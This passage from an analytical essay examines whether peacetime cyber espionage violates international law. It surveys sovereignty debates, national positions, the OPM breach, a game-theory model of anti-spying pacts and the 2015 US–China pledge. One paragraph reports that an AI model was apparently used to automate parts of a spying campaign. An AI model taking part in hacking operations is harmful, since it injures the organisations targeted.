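The experts disagreed about which methods break that rule. The majority thought that a spy who copies data over the internet from abroad does not violate international law, however much the spy takes. A few (normally one or two people in the *Manual*, Jensen explains) thought that the copying could be severe enough to be unlawful. In the case of an agent who enters the country and plugs a USB stick into a government computer, none of the experts thought that taking the data was unlawful, but the majority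 thought that the agent's presence violated sovereignty. The others treated espionage as an exception to sovereignty, which is the strongest form of the view that spying is permitted.

Under the majority's position, an officer who copies a file inside a building abroad puts his government in breach, but a colleague who copies the same file from his own country does not. This distinction is odd but defensible, because the rule against sending agents to work in another country is old and clear, whereas internet traffic crosses borders all the time. Still, neither officer has done any damage, so the majority needs to explain why that excuses only the one who stayed home. The experts who would excuse both officers are at least consistent.

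### A breach of sovereignty

Terry, a German law professor, also treats the two officers alike, but he would condemn both. He starts with another passage of the *Lotus* judgment, which gives governments freedom at home but also says that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another's territory unless a rule allows it. In his view, a spy who copies data from a server is acting in the country where the server is, even if the spy is somewhere else. He adds that the copying is a governmental act, since the local police would often need a court order to get the same data.

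Terry then argues that a breach of sovereignty does not require harm. A foreign aircraft that crosses a border without permission violates sovereignty even if it damages nothing. When a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States in early 2023, American officials called its presence a clear violation of sovereignty and of international law, without alleging any damage. Police who investigate a crime in another country without its consent also breach its sovereignty. He sees no reason to treat computers differently, because general rules apply to new technology until states change them. He relies on the International Court of Justice, which took that approach to nuclear weapons in 1996, and on the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who had already made the case for "pure" sovereignty in cyberspace.

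Jensen reasonably replies that states have never applied sovereignty in the same way everywhere. An aircraft needs permission to fly over a country, but a satellite may pass over and photograph the same military bases. He quotes a 1999 American defence department study that gives a historical explanation. Aviation grew up during the First World War, when everyone could see what aircraft did to cities, so states adopted strict rules. The first satellites looked like harmless scientific instruments that nobody could stop, and free passage quickly became custom. Jensen thinks states' conduct so far leaves room for remote operations on foreign computers that do not interfere with the functions of government.

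The dispute is therefore about who bears the burden of proof. Terry starts from a general rule against entering another state's territory, so anyone who wants an exemption for harmless intrusions must show that states have accepted one. Ney starts from freedom of action, which puts the burden on anyone who wants a ban. Because states disagree in public, neither burden can be met, and the answer depends on the starting point. Terry's seems sounder for a government that already accepts sovereignty as a binding rule, as most governments with published positions do. But custom depends on conduct as well as statements, and states have not behaved as if remote spying were clearly unlawful.

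### What governments have said

Most governments have not published a position of their own. Digital Watch reports that the chair of the second OEWG counted 32 states and two regional groupings that had.

The United Kingdom goes furthest in denying that sovereignty prohibits peacetime espionage. In 2018 its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, argued that sovereignty is only a principle from which other rules derive, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. Spying would then be unlawful only if it broke one of those rules. The ban on intervention requires coercion, an attempt to force a state to change its behaviour on matters that are its own to decide. Secretly copying files doesn't force a state to do anything, so on the British view ordinary espionage is lawful, though using the files afterwards to blackmail a minister might not be. Terry reports that France, Germany and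 Canada explicitly rejected the British argument. When NATO's members described sovereignty as a binding rule in their 2020 cyber doctrine, the United Kingdom added a reservation.

The United States has shifted its emphasis. Ney said in 2020 that his department's view was similar in some ways to the British one. In a 2021 submission to the UN, which CCDCOE also quotes, the United States accepted that an operation short of force or intervention could sometimes violate international law, but said that remote operations on foreign computers are not unlawful in themselves. It considered this clearest when the operations have minimal or no effects. Most spying fits that description. Terry places Germany, the Netherlands, Canada and the Czech Republic in the same broad camp because they also require some harm or effect for a violation, though they disagree on how much.

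According to Terry, France and Iran reject any such threshold. He also counts China and Russia among the states that reject it, because they objected to a clause of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime that lets a state reach some computer data in another country without that country's consent. This inference is weak, because a government can oppose a treaty that gives foreign police access to its computers without believing that its own intelligence service breaks the law abroad. Terry himself describes both countries as well known for massive cyber espionage.

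The African Union, which has 55 member states, has published the broadest rule. Paragraph 16 of its January 2024 common position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, declares unlawful "any unauthorized access by a State" to computer infrastructure on a foreign state's territory, however little harm the access causes. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) reads this as a choice of "pure" over "relative" sovereignty. The paragraphs on sovereignty do not contain the word "espionage", but they leave no obvious room for an exception. The reason given for rejecting a harm threshold is that it would favour powerful states, because others lack the means to make use of it.

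According to a later, more cautious paragraph, intercepting communications across borders may violate the right to privacy, "in addition to potentially violating" sovereignty. The two passages are compatible if the caution concerns interception without access to equipment in the country, for example by satellite or from a cable at sea.

The drafters of the Common African Position knew that their text concerned espionage. In *The Common African Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*, published on EJIL: Talk!, the African Union's special rapporteur, Mohamed Helal, writes that experts from a committee of African intelligence services were present throughout the drafting because the lawfulness of espionage was "contentious". The Peace and Security Council adopted the text unanimously, and the African Union records that its Assembly later endorsed it. Editors of the *Tallinn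 Manual* had helped to train the delegates, but the delegates did not adopt the view of most of the manual's experts.

Terry argues that the African position deserves extra weight because vulnerable states are "specially affected" by espionage, and courts examine the practice of specially affected states with particular care when they identify custom. Helal's account does not quite support this, since he writes that African states are neither the principal targets of hostile cyber operations nor among the leading states that conduct them. The African states' agreement shows that many governments reject a harm threshold, but it is weaker evidence about whether the states that do most of the spying accept a limit on it.

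In its position of April 2024, published in CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*, Austria explicitly says that cyber espionage, "including industrial cyber espionage against corporations", may violate sovereignty. In its example, a state hacks another's foreign ministry to read internal communications, and the ministry has to shut down the whole system and build a temporary replacement. Austria regards this as a violation but does not make clear whether the spying or the shutdown is decisive. Just Security, an American online law journal, asks why other harmless intrusions should escape the rule if spying on a chip manufacturer breaches it. It also notes Austria's statement that planting "logic bombs" in foreign networks in advance cannot be justified as a countermeasure. Only unlawful acts need that justification, so Austria seems to regard such planting as unlawful too.

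In 2025, states still disagreed about how far international law restricts peacetime cyber operations. According to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, New Zealand updated its statement to say that sovereignty does not prohibit every unauthorised intrusion into a foreign system, which leaves room for some spying. By contrast, Thailand's position, published in July 2025, treats operations below the level of force as internationally wrongful. CADE describes South Korea's view of sovereignty as close to Thailand's.

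| Government | Is respect for sovereignty a binding rule in cyberspace? | Does remote copying without damage breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No, only a principle | No |
| United States | Not settled | Not in itself |
| Germany, Netherlands, Canada, Czech Republic | Yes | Not without some harm or effect |
| France | Yes | Yes, on Terry's reading |
| Austria | Yes | It may |
| African Union | Yes | Yes |
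| New Zealand | Yes | Not always |

### Why the spy can be a criminal when the state is not in breach

Spying may be lawful under international law even though almost every country punishes foreign spies. A single parliament can pass a criminal statute that applies to people, whereas a new rule of international law applies to states and needs other states to accept it, including those whose own intelligence services it would restrict. A government can therefore make it a crime to steal its secrets while authorising its own agency to steal other countries' secrets, and Jensen notes that a number of states have done this explicitly. Under American law, stealing a company's trade secrets for a foreign government is a serious crime, but that law does not stop American agencies from collecting information abroad.

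A state can apply its criminal law to a hacker who has never visited it. The Tallinn experts agreed that a state has jurisdiction over cyber activities that are completed on its territory or have substantial effects there. But its officers may not arrest the hacker in another country without that country's consent, and his own government will not hand him over if it ordered the theft.

### What a victim can do

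A victim can always take steps that are unfriendly but lawful, which lawyers call retorsion. It can protest in private or in public, expel diplomats without giving a reason, and impose sanctions that do not break its trade or other treaties. In April 2021 the United States expelled ten Russian officials and sanctioned Russian companies, partly in response to SolarWinds. Russia expelled ten Americans in return, as it was also entitled to do.

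An indictment, by contrast, names individuals and sets out evidence. The accused will probably never stand trial if they stay at home, but they can no longer travel safely to countries that extradite suspects to the victim state. An indictment also does not require the government to say whether the other state has broken international law. Governments often leave that vague in their public accusations too. In 2018, several Western countries accused Russian military intelligence of a series of operations, including some against the global chemical weapons watchdog. They condemned its disregard for international law but did not specify which operations had violated it.

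A victim can also deceive the intruder. The Tallinn experts agreed that a state may set up a "honeypot", a tempting but worthless store of data that lets it study the thief's methods. Most of them thought the state could even hide malicious software in this data, so that thieves infect their own system by stealing it.

If the spying was unlawful, the victim can also demand that the other state stop and make reparation, and it can take countermeasures. These must not involve force, must be proportionate to the injury, and must aim to bring the other state back into compliance. The victim should normally give notice first, though Austria and the Tallinn experts would waive this where a warning would defeat the purpose. It generally cannot ask an ally to take countermeasures on its behalf. Most of the Tallinn experts considered countermeasures by an uninjured state unlawful, and Austria would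 allow them only for breaches of duties owed to the whole international community, which cyber operations rarely involve.

Strict sovereignty has a drawback for the victim, because it also protects the thief's computers. The African Union says that a state may not exercise enforcement authority on foreign territory in response to unlawful cyber activities, even if doing so causes no harm. It reserved its position on countermeasures, so its text leaves open whether a victim could enter the thief's server to delete the stolen files.

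### One theft under each view

Suppose an intelligence service in state A uses a stolen password to enter a server in state B. The server belongs to a private company that designs jet engines. The service copies the designs from its own offices and damages nothing.

If international law permits spying, state A has done nothing unlawful. State B can expel A's diplomats, charge the officers and impose sanctions, but it has no legal claim to compensation. B may also copy A's engine designs in return.

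If international law neither permits nor forbids spying, state B's case depends on how the service obtained the files. On the Tallinn majority's view, entering remotely without causing damage breaks no rule, so B still has no case. It does have one if the service sent an officer to the factory, and perhaps if the copying crashed the server.

If unauthorised access breaches sovereignty, state A was in breach as soon as its service logged in, before it had copied anything. The company's private ownership does not matter, because the African Union's rule covers infrastructure on a state's territory, whoever owns it. B can demand reparation, but A cannot give back knowledge, and B cannot verify that A has deleted every copy.

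| How the service gets the files | Spying is an exception to sovereignty | Tallinn majority | Any unauthorised access is a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely, without damage | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Through an officer at the factory | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Remotely, crashing the server | Unclear | Unlawful if the harm is serious enough | Unlawful |

Most writers, including the Tallinn experts, see no separate rule in general international law for stealing commercial secrets, so these results would be the same for model weights as for engine designs. The company itself has little legal recourse. According to CCDCOE, states disagree on whether the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property protects trade secrets against foreign spies. It is also unclear whether the company could sue state A in B's courts, where A would probably claim state immunity.

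The location of the server can matter more than the nationality of its owner. If the company had rented space in a data centre in state C, the intrusion would have taken place on C's territory and, on Terry's reasoning, breached C's sovereignty. State B, whose company lost the designs, could not claim a breach of its own territory, and C might see little reason to confront A over a foreign company's engine designs.

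## Why states resist limits on spying

Governments could settle this uncertainty by agreeing on a rule for peacetime espionage, but more than twenty years of UN talks on cyber operations did not produce one. In a March 2026 commentary for RUSI, James Lewis, the consultant to the 2015 expert group, writes that this was because the governments with the strongest cyber forces refused to discuss spying, and that leaving it out allowed everyone to agree on the rest.

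### How the omission made agreement possible

Lewis names crime, espionage and warfare as the main problems of cyberspace, and he thinks the UN groups dealt with none of them. Crime went to another UN body. The groups discussed offensive operations only in general terms and left out privacy and data protection because they considered these outside international security.

Leaving espionage out helped the 2015 group reach the consensus it needed, because its most powerful members all had large intelligence services. A limit on spying would have required each of them to stop doing something it did every day, whereas a norm against wrecking power stations required them to give up much less. In Lewis's view, the talks therefore skipped the most important threats to peace in cyberspace, which any later body will now find hard to take up.

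Lewis writes that some Western powers were not unhappy when Russia and China resisted references to the law of armed conflict, because the impasse left them free to act. He concludes that no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations. Those operations depend on espionage, so the same powers also avoid discussing it.

Fear might have led states to accept limits on spying, as it led the United States and the Soviet Union to begin decades of arms talks after they came close to nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Lewis argues that cyber operations have never frightened governments in this way. Companies are often the victims of spying, but they had little chance to argue for limits. Lewis recalls a dinner in 2013 at which a large American technology company invited the UN negotiators to speak, and none of them did.

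Lewis's account of the motives rests largely on his own experience, but it is more convincing than the duller explanation that the UN committee responsible for the talks deals with disarmament and nobody thought spying belonged there. States added other subjects when they wanted to, including the theft of cryptocurrency in 2025. They were not completely silent on spying, since China proposed a ban on cyber espionage in writing during the first OEWG.

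### Warning of attack

States have long spied to find out whether another country is about to attack. In October 1962 an American U-2 aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. The aircraft had entered Cuban airspace without permission, which was unlawful on almost any view, but the photographs gave President Kennedy several days to choose a response before the sites were ready. Sixty years later, the American and British governments used secret intelligence to warn that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. The warning did not prevent the invasion, but it gave Ukraine's allies time to prepare their response.

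Defenders of espionage argue from cases like these that it makes peace more stable. A government that can see its rival's forces is harder to surprise and has less reason to assume the worst. It may also decide not to attack if it knows the other side would see the attack coming. On this view, a ban on spying would be dangerous even if everyone obeyed it, because governments would have to guess what their rivals were doing.

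Critics can point to cases in which intelligence made matters worse. The American and British governments used their agencies' mistaken judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons to justify the 2003 war. In the early 1980s the Soviet leadership ordered its intelligence officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack, and they reported such signs, including some they did not believe. Intelligence can reassure a government only if it is accurate and the government is willing to accept reassuring evidence.

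Most of the good examples of stabilising espionage come from cameras, radio receivers and human agents. They are much weaker evidence that breaking into a rival's military networks is stabilising. A program hidden in a missile silo's computers might be able to disable the silo, which a satellite photographing it cannot do, so a rival that discovered the program could take it for the beginning of an attack.

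### Checking that others keep their promises

Governments also spy to check whether other states are keeping their treaties, and some treaties protect this kind of spying. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited the weapons that each side could build to shoot down the other's missiles. Neither side would accept the other's word about what it had built, so each relied on its own "national technical means" of verification. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives satellite reconnaissance as an example.

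Article XII of the treaty requires each side to use its technical means in a way that is consistent with generally recognised principles of international law. Neither side may interfere with the other's means when they are used in this way, for instance by blinding or jamming a satellite used to count its missile launchers. Neither side may deliberately hide things to impede verification, though it need not change its existing building practices. The treaty also created a joint commission, which could discuss unintended interference.

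Article X of the 2010 *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* on strategic weapons, usually called New START, has almost the same three clauses. It adds that the ban on concealment applies at test ranges, where a side might otherwise hide which missile belongs to which launcher. It exempts shelters that protect weapons from the weather, and cover or concealment practices at intercontinental missile bases. The two countries also had inspections, but they collected most of the information they needed through their own technical means, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

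These clauses are an exception to the usual silence about espionage, because two rivals agreed in a binding text to let themselves be watched. The protection covers only lawful means, which include satellites but not spy aircraft inside the other country's airspace. Neither article mentions agents or hacking, and whether remote hacking could qualify would depend on the unsettled debate over whether it violates sovereignty.

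The treaties therefore support an exception for verification rather than a general freedom to spy. A ban on cyber espionage could leave satellites alone, but satellites cannot detect everything. A photograph of a missile launcher, for example, does not show how far the missile can fly. At a 2015 U.S. Senate hearing, a senator asked about press reports that Russia had again tested a cruise missile forbidden by a 1987 treaty. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, answered that the administration believed "very strongly" that Russia had broken the treaty, which Russia denied. Governments rarely explain what evidence they have besides photographs.

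Intelligence also supports agreements that have no inspectors. Lewis's example is the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding arrangement in which states promise to restrict exports of missile technology. Its members checked compliance by sharing intelligence, and he says there were very few breaches. He thinks this worked partly because the members had a common view of the danger.

Washington and Moscow promised in the ABM Treaty and New START not to interfere with each other's satellites. Those promises ended when the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 and New START expired on 5 February 2026. New START's inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Both states now have less legal protection for their satellites and other technical means of monitoring, and they need the intelligence more because they can no longer send inspectors.

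A state that gave up all cyber espionage would lose one of the best ways to check whether other states had done the same. Evidence of what a foreign hacking unit is doing often lies inside that unit's own networks. When the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2015 to stop one kind of commercial cyber theft, American spy agencies had to find out whether China was keeping the promise.

### Terrorists and saboteurs

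Terrorist groups do not publish their plans or sign treaties, and they often operate from countries whose governments cannot or will not stop them. Michael Hayden, who ran the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, and later the CIA, described how the NSA's work has changed in the 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *General Michael Hayden on the War on Terror* (2017). The agency once mostly caught radio signals that others had chosen to transmit, but it is now also authorised to "break and enter into adversary networks" and take information the owners never meant to send.

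Encryption has made such break-ins more important. Admiral Michael Rogers, who led the NSA in 2015, told the Senate that more and more communications were encrypted end to end, at a level his agency found difficult to overcome. An agency that cannot read a message in transit can still try to read it on the sender's phone. If that phone is abroad, a strict ban on unauthorised access to foreign devices would prohibit this.

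An exception for terrorism would only partly solve the problem. Governments disagree about who is a terrorist, and some use the word for exiled journalists and opposition politicians. An intelligence agency could also break into a foreign telephone company to follow one suspect, then keep the access for other purposes. Even a justified exception might cover most of what intelligence agencies already do.

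Military planners also have reason to resist limits, because they depend on the same kind of access as spies. In his written statement to the Senate hearing, Work warned that intrusions into critical infrastructure might give hostile actors the means to disrupt it in a crisis. Rogers, who also commanded the American military's cyber forces, said at the same hearing that his command was producing options "to hold at risk what our adversaries truly value", especially in "phase zero", the period before a conflict begins. He did not describe the methods, but a force would almost certainly have to study a network before it could threaten it.

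A rule against cyber espionage would therefore also restrict preparation for war. Lewis suggests separating the two with a norm that would let states continue ordinary spying but bar them in peacetime from placing malware on other countries' infrastructure for later disruption. He concedes that no nation will renounce surprise attack, but thinks even this limited restraint would be stabilising. A norm about malware would also not cover intruders such as Volt Typhoon, who left little malware behind.

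### Unequal rivals

A ban on spying would hurt some states more than others. When Russia proposed a binding cyber agreement in 1998, the United States had no reason to give up its lead in return for a promise from a weaker rival, and it has been suspicious of the idea ever since.

The balance has since become harder to judge. Lewis estimates that perhaps fifty countries now have offensive cyber capabilities. At the 2015 hearing, senators asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether cyber was the one field in which the United States lacked a significant advantage. He said this was "probably true", but added that the United States had not shown what it could do. Rogers judged that China hacked American targets the most and that Russia was more skilled.

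Each government knows its own spying successes better than its rivals', so it may overrate its lead. This weakens the incentive to bargain that uncertainty about who is ahead might otherwise create. After meeting Xi Jinping in May 2026, Donald Trump said he had told him that "we do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about". He added that the Americans probably did know what China was doing to them, according to Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026). A leader who believes he is ahead has little reason to give up his own spying in exchange for an end to the other side's.

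Limits on spying would also affect open and closed societies differently. Anyone can read the American defence budget, watch congressional hearings and apply for a job at an American technology company. A foreign government can learn much less about China's armed forces from public sources. If both countries stopped spying, China would still know a good deal about the United States, and American officials would reasonably see this as a bad exchange. Lewis proposes that states tell each other more about the size, budgets and doctrines of their cyber forces. That would narrow the gap a little, but only if the most secretive governments agreed to it.

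### The theft of the American personnel records

In 2015 the American government discovered that intruders had copied records from its Office of Personnel Management, which holds federal employees' files. The records included some five million sets of fingerprints and information from background checks on about 21 million people. People who apply for secret work must give investigators details of their families, debts and foreign contacts, so the files could help a foreign intelligence service identify spies or put pressure on officials.

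In June 2015, Clapper named China as the "leading suspect" in the OPM breach, becoming the first member of the administration to publicly accuse a particular country (Federal News Network, *U.S. intelligence chief calls China 'leading suspect' in OPM breach*). In the same answer, he said that one had to "salute the Chinese for what they did" and added that he did not think the United States would "hesitate for a minute" if it had the same opportunity (PJ Media, *Director of National Intelligence*, 2015). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it "absurd logic" to blame China while the investigation was still going on (Lincoln Daily News, *U.S. intelligence chief*).

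Hayden, by then retired, was blunter. He called the theft "honorable espionage work" and the records a "legitimate foreign intelligence target" in The Hill's *Ex-CIA head*. He blamed his government for failing to protect them, and said that as head of the CIA or the NSA he would have taken the Chinese equivalent without asking permission.

These officials thought the theft was harmful. Clapper told the Senate that it could expose people working under cover and would cause trouble for years. Techdirt's *US Intelligence Community's Cavalier Attitude Towards OPM Hack* (2015), a critical commentary, says that the theft forced the CIA to move employees out of China quickly. Clapper still classed the operation as "theft or espionage" rather than an attack, and the distinction affected what the government was prepared to do in response.

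The District Sentinel's *Spy Chief* reports that when Adam Schiff, a senior member of the House intelligence committee, called that September for more international rules on intelligence gathering, Clapper answered with the proverb about people in glass houses. Welna (2015), covering the same hearing for American public radio, noted that the administration had announced no sanctions over the theft of the personnel records. It had acted against five Chinese military officers the year before, but over alleged spying for commercial gain. Akin Gump's *OPM and Where The Lines Are* (2015) points out that in June, too, senior officials had condemned the theft of companies' secrets in the same week that Clapper praised the people who had stolen the government's.

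At a Senate hearing on 29 September, Joe Manchin asked why the United States did not retaliate for the theft of fighter aircraft designs, since China's J-31 seemed to copy the American F-35. Clapper replied that the United States also practised cyber espionage and was "not bad at it", and he repeated his warning that people in glass houses should not throw stones. John McCain, who chaired the committee, called the reply "astounding". Clapper protested that he had not said the theft was a good thing, only that both nations did it.

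Intelligence chiefs are not neutral about new limits on their profession, and the senators' anger shows that they did not speak for everyone, but their remarks are good evidence of how the agencies reason. They wanted to punish theft for the benefit of companies, which they said the United States did not commit, and to tolerate theft for the benefit of governments, which it did commit. In 2016, after American officials had accused Russia of stealing Democratic Party emails, Hayden regarded the theft itself as ordinary state espionage but objected to Russia's use of the emails as a weapon, according to The Washington Times (2016).

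### The case for limits

Lewis criticizes the omission he describes. He ranks cyber espionage alongside offensive operations as the greatest risk to peace from cyberspace, and wants states to start discussing both, even if agreement takes many years.

Spying can be mistaken for the start of a war. A government that finds an intruder in its air defence network may have only hours to decide which it is facing, with incomplete evidence and when relations are already bad. Ashton Carter, the American defence secretary in 2015, warned of miscalculation and escalation from hostile cyber activity, and Rogers repeated the warning to the Senate. Even after years of investigation, people can disagree about an intruder's purpose. American officials concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage, but when a reporter asked Trump about those intrusions in 2026, he replied, "you don't know that".

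Those who argue that espionage promotes stability reply that states have found thousands of foreign spies in their networks without going to war over any of them. This record is somewhat reassuring, but it provides little evidence about what would happen after an intrusion into nuclear command systems during a real crisis. That case matters most, and states have hardly any experience of it.

Spying also harms people who have no part in the contest between governments. The 21 million people in the American personnel files included applicants' relatives and associates, and their fingerprints cannot be replaced. Companies lose contracts as well as designs. At the 2015 hearing, Senator Jeff Sessions described a foreign company whose bid for a contract had been obtained by Chinese hackers, and which complained that it was hard to win when a competitor knew its price. Officials who treat a theft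 as fair play between professionals, as Hayden did, consider the harm to the agency that failed to protect the files but tend to forget the people described in them.

Tolerance may also encourage more theft. At the Senate hearing, McCain quoted a recent remark by Rogers that other states saw few consequences for aggressive behaviour in cyberspace and were therefore willing to do more. *OPM computer attack highlights bigger issue* (Garamone, 2015) reports that Clapper had made a similar point in June, when he said that such intrusions would continue until the United States could create a real deterrent. This is difficult to reconcile with his advice about glass houses, because a government cannot easily deter an act that it says it would commit itself.

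The newest argument for limits is that artificial intelligence is reducing the skilled labour that espionage requires. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused China of using Claude to automate parts of a spying campaign against about thirty organisations (Axios, *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, May 2026). Anthropic said the intruders got into only a few of their targets. The case still matters because a shortage of skilled hackers has always forced spy agencies to choose their targets. If software can do much of the hackers' work, that shortage no longer protects the less interesting targets.

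When spying takes fewer resources, governments have more to fear from each other and more to gain by continuing. Axios reports that the NSA was already testing Mythos, another Anthropic model, and notes that neither country can easily ask for restraint while both are testing what such models can do in an attack. The same tools may help defenders find intruders sooner. Whether a pact could survive depends partly on whether the tools help spies more than defenders.

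### Why a pact against spying is hard to keep

A state that breaks a promise not to spy may never be caught, whereas one that breaks a promise not to test nuclear weapons will probably be caught within hours, because instruments around the world record the explosion. Lewis writes that violations of sovereignty in cyberspace are routine and "not immediately detectable", and that governments have grown used to them. He considers an international inspectorate technically difficult and politically unacceptable. Even a victim that finds an intruder still has to show which government, if any, was responsible.

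A simple repeated game with invented payoffs can illustrate the problem. Two equally skilled states agree not to spy on each other. In any year, a state that spies gains V, the value of what it learns minus the cost of learning it, and its rival loses L. If both keep the pact, neither gains or loses. If both spy, each gets V − L, so both are better off with the pact whenever L is larger than V.

Suppose one of them cheats for a year and gains V. With probability p the other notices and ends the pact. Both then spy from the following year onwards, which costs the cheat L − V every year. Governments care less about later years, so let d be the weight that a state gives to next year compared with this one. A d of 0.9 means that a loss next year counts for nine-tenths of the same loss now. The whole stream of future losses is then worth d × (L − V)/(1 − d) today. Since the state suffers it only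 with probability p, honesty pays if:

p × d × (L − V)/(1 − d) ≥ V

Rearranging this gives the condition under which the pact holds:

L ≥ V × (1 + (1 − d)/(d × p))

| Chance that the victim notices a breach (p) | Smallest L that keeps the pact, patient states (d = 0.9) | Smallest L that keeps the pact, impatient states (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.22V | 21V |
| 0.1 | 2.11V | 11V |
| 0.5 | 1.22V | 3V |
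| 1 | 1.11V | 2V |

If states value each year at 0.9 times the year before (d = 0.9) and spying has a one-in-ten chance of discovery, a pact against spying holds only if being spied on hurts more than twice as much as spying helps. If the loss is 1.5 times the gain, both states would be better off without spying, but each would cheat and the pact would fail. Raising the chance of discovery to one in two would make it hold. Better detection can do more for a pact than warmer relations. A pact is hardest to sustain with a government that expects to lose office or go to war soon, because it gives little weight to later years.

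False accusations weaken the pact further. Independent criminals may break into a foreign network, and the victim may blame the criminals' government. Suppose an honest state has a one-in-ten chance of being accused each year, a cheat has a one-in-two chance, and any accusation ends the pact. With d = 0.9, the smallest sufficient L rises from 1.22V to 1.53V. If an honest state is as likely to be blamed as a cheat, no loss is large enough, because keeping the promise brings no benefit.

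When states differ in skill, a pact against spying holds only if each of them does better by complying than by cheating. Suppose A gains 10 a year by spying on B and loses 8 a year when B spies on it, while B gains 4 and loses 12. If both spy, A nets 2 and B nets −8, so B wants a pact and A refuses one, even if every breach would be detected. B could offer A something else, such as a trade concession, for as long as the pact lasts. If each state values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's (d = 0.9) and a breach has a 50% chance of being detected each year (p = 0.5), any concession worth between about 4.2 and 7.1 a year would give both a reason to comply. If the chance of detection is only 10%, A would need at least 13.1 a year to comply, but B would do better by cheating if it had to give more than 3.6, so no bargain is possible.

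Cheaper spying can break a pact that previously held. Suppose each state gains V = 1 from spying, net of costs, and loses L = 1.5 from being spied on. Each state discounts the next period's payoffs by a factor of d = 0.9, and a breach is noticed with probability p = 0.5. The pact then holds if L is at least 1.22. If automation cuts the cost of an operation so that V rises to 1.3, L must be at least 1.59 and the pact collapses, unless automation also raises L enough or makes breaches sufficiently easier to notice.

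In the game, a single breach ends the agreement, whereas governments rarely abandon an agreement so quickly. Making the game more forgiving would not help sustain cooperation, because a lighter penalty makes cheating more attractive. The game can also account for the argument that espionage stabilises relations. If spying sometimes reassures a rival that no attack is coming, L is smaller than the victim's complaints suggest, and a general ban is less worth having.

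V and L also vary from one target to another. Every intelligence service wants to read foreign ministries' messages, so a pact that protects them has to hold despite a very large V. Most services would gain much less from spying on a children's hospital, and an intrusion could do the hospital serious harm. A pact limited to hospitals could therefore hold even if its members caught relatively few breaches.

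## Limits on spying that states have accepted

States have accepted a few limits on spying. Some restrict its purpose, as when a government promises not to steal business secrets to help its own companies. Others protect particular targets, such as an embassy's files, whatever the spy's purpose. Promises about purpose date mostly from 2015 and are voluntary, while the protection of embassies is centuries old and now rests on a treaty that binds almost every state.

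### The pledge of September 2015

The commercial-theft pledge between the United States and China followed more than two years of growing American pressure. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, begins its account in February 2013, when Mandiant, a firm that FireEye later bought, accused a unit of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) of years of theft from companies. Edward Snowden's leaks soon drew attention to American spying instead. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five PLA officers with commercial cyber theft, the first such charges against foreign officials. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreigners who stole trade secrets by cyber means.

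News of planned sanctions threatened to overshadow Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2015, Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations brief. Beijing therefore sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest officials, to negotiate. Nine days before the summit's main announcement, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

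The two presidents announced their agreement on 25 September. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), neither government will carry out or "knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by cyber means, and the promise extends to trade secrets and other business information that a company keeps confidential. The promise covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

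The phrase "knowingly support" also appears in norm 13(f), and it leaves the same gap for governments that ignore what their hackers are doing. The pledge binds governments, so a private hacker who robs a foreign company for his own profit does not put his government in breach. The pledge also covers only cyber theft. However, an earlier item on trade in the same Chinese document says that states should not support the misappropriation of intellectual property for their companies' benefit. That item does not mention computers, but it uses "should" where the cyber pledge uses "will".

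The two governments also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, to meet twice a year, and a hotline for disputes over requests for help. Neither mechanism had the authority to decide whether a theft had breached the pledge.

At the news conference, Obama said that the American government did not engage in cyber economic espionage for commercial gain. If so, the pledge required no change from the United States, only from China. In return, China got a state visit without sanctions. Obama kept the threat of sanctions open when he announced the deal, asking, "Are words followed by action?" (Los Angeles Times, *Obama, China’s Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying*, 2015).

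### How other governments copied it

Britain obtained a similar promise during Xi's visit to London in October 2015, and the UK government republished it in the text of a later security dialogue. In November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, India and Brazil as well as China and the United States, met in Antalya, Turkey. In their communiqué (G20, 2015) they affirmed that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property", followed by the American wording on intent. Obama told reporters that the United States had drafted the G20's norms, according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*.

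Australia and China made their promise on 21 April 2017 at the first meeting of a new security dialogue (Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Australia-China High-Level Security Dialogue*, 2017). Canada followed on 22 June, when its national security adviser agreed a text with a senior Chinese party official (Prime Minister of Canada, 2017). The G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, adopted similar language in 2016. Segal and Laskai count the G7 statement among those China approved, but China is not a member of the G7.

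| Text | Obligation | Support for theft by others | Forbidden purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States–China, September 2015 | "will" | "knowingly support" | Advantage to companies or commercial sectors |
| Britain–China, October 2015 | Agree "not to" | "support" | Competitive advantage |
| G20, November 2015 | "should" | "support" | Advantage to companies or commercial sectors |
| Australia–China, April 2017 | "would" | "support" | Competitive advantage |
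| Canada–China, June 2017 | "would" | "knowingly support" | Advantage to companies or commercial sectors |

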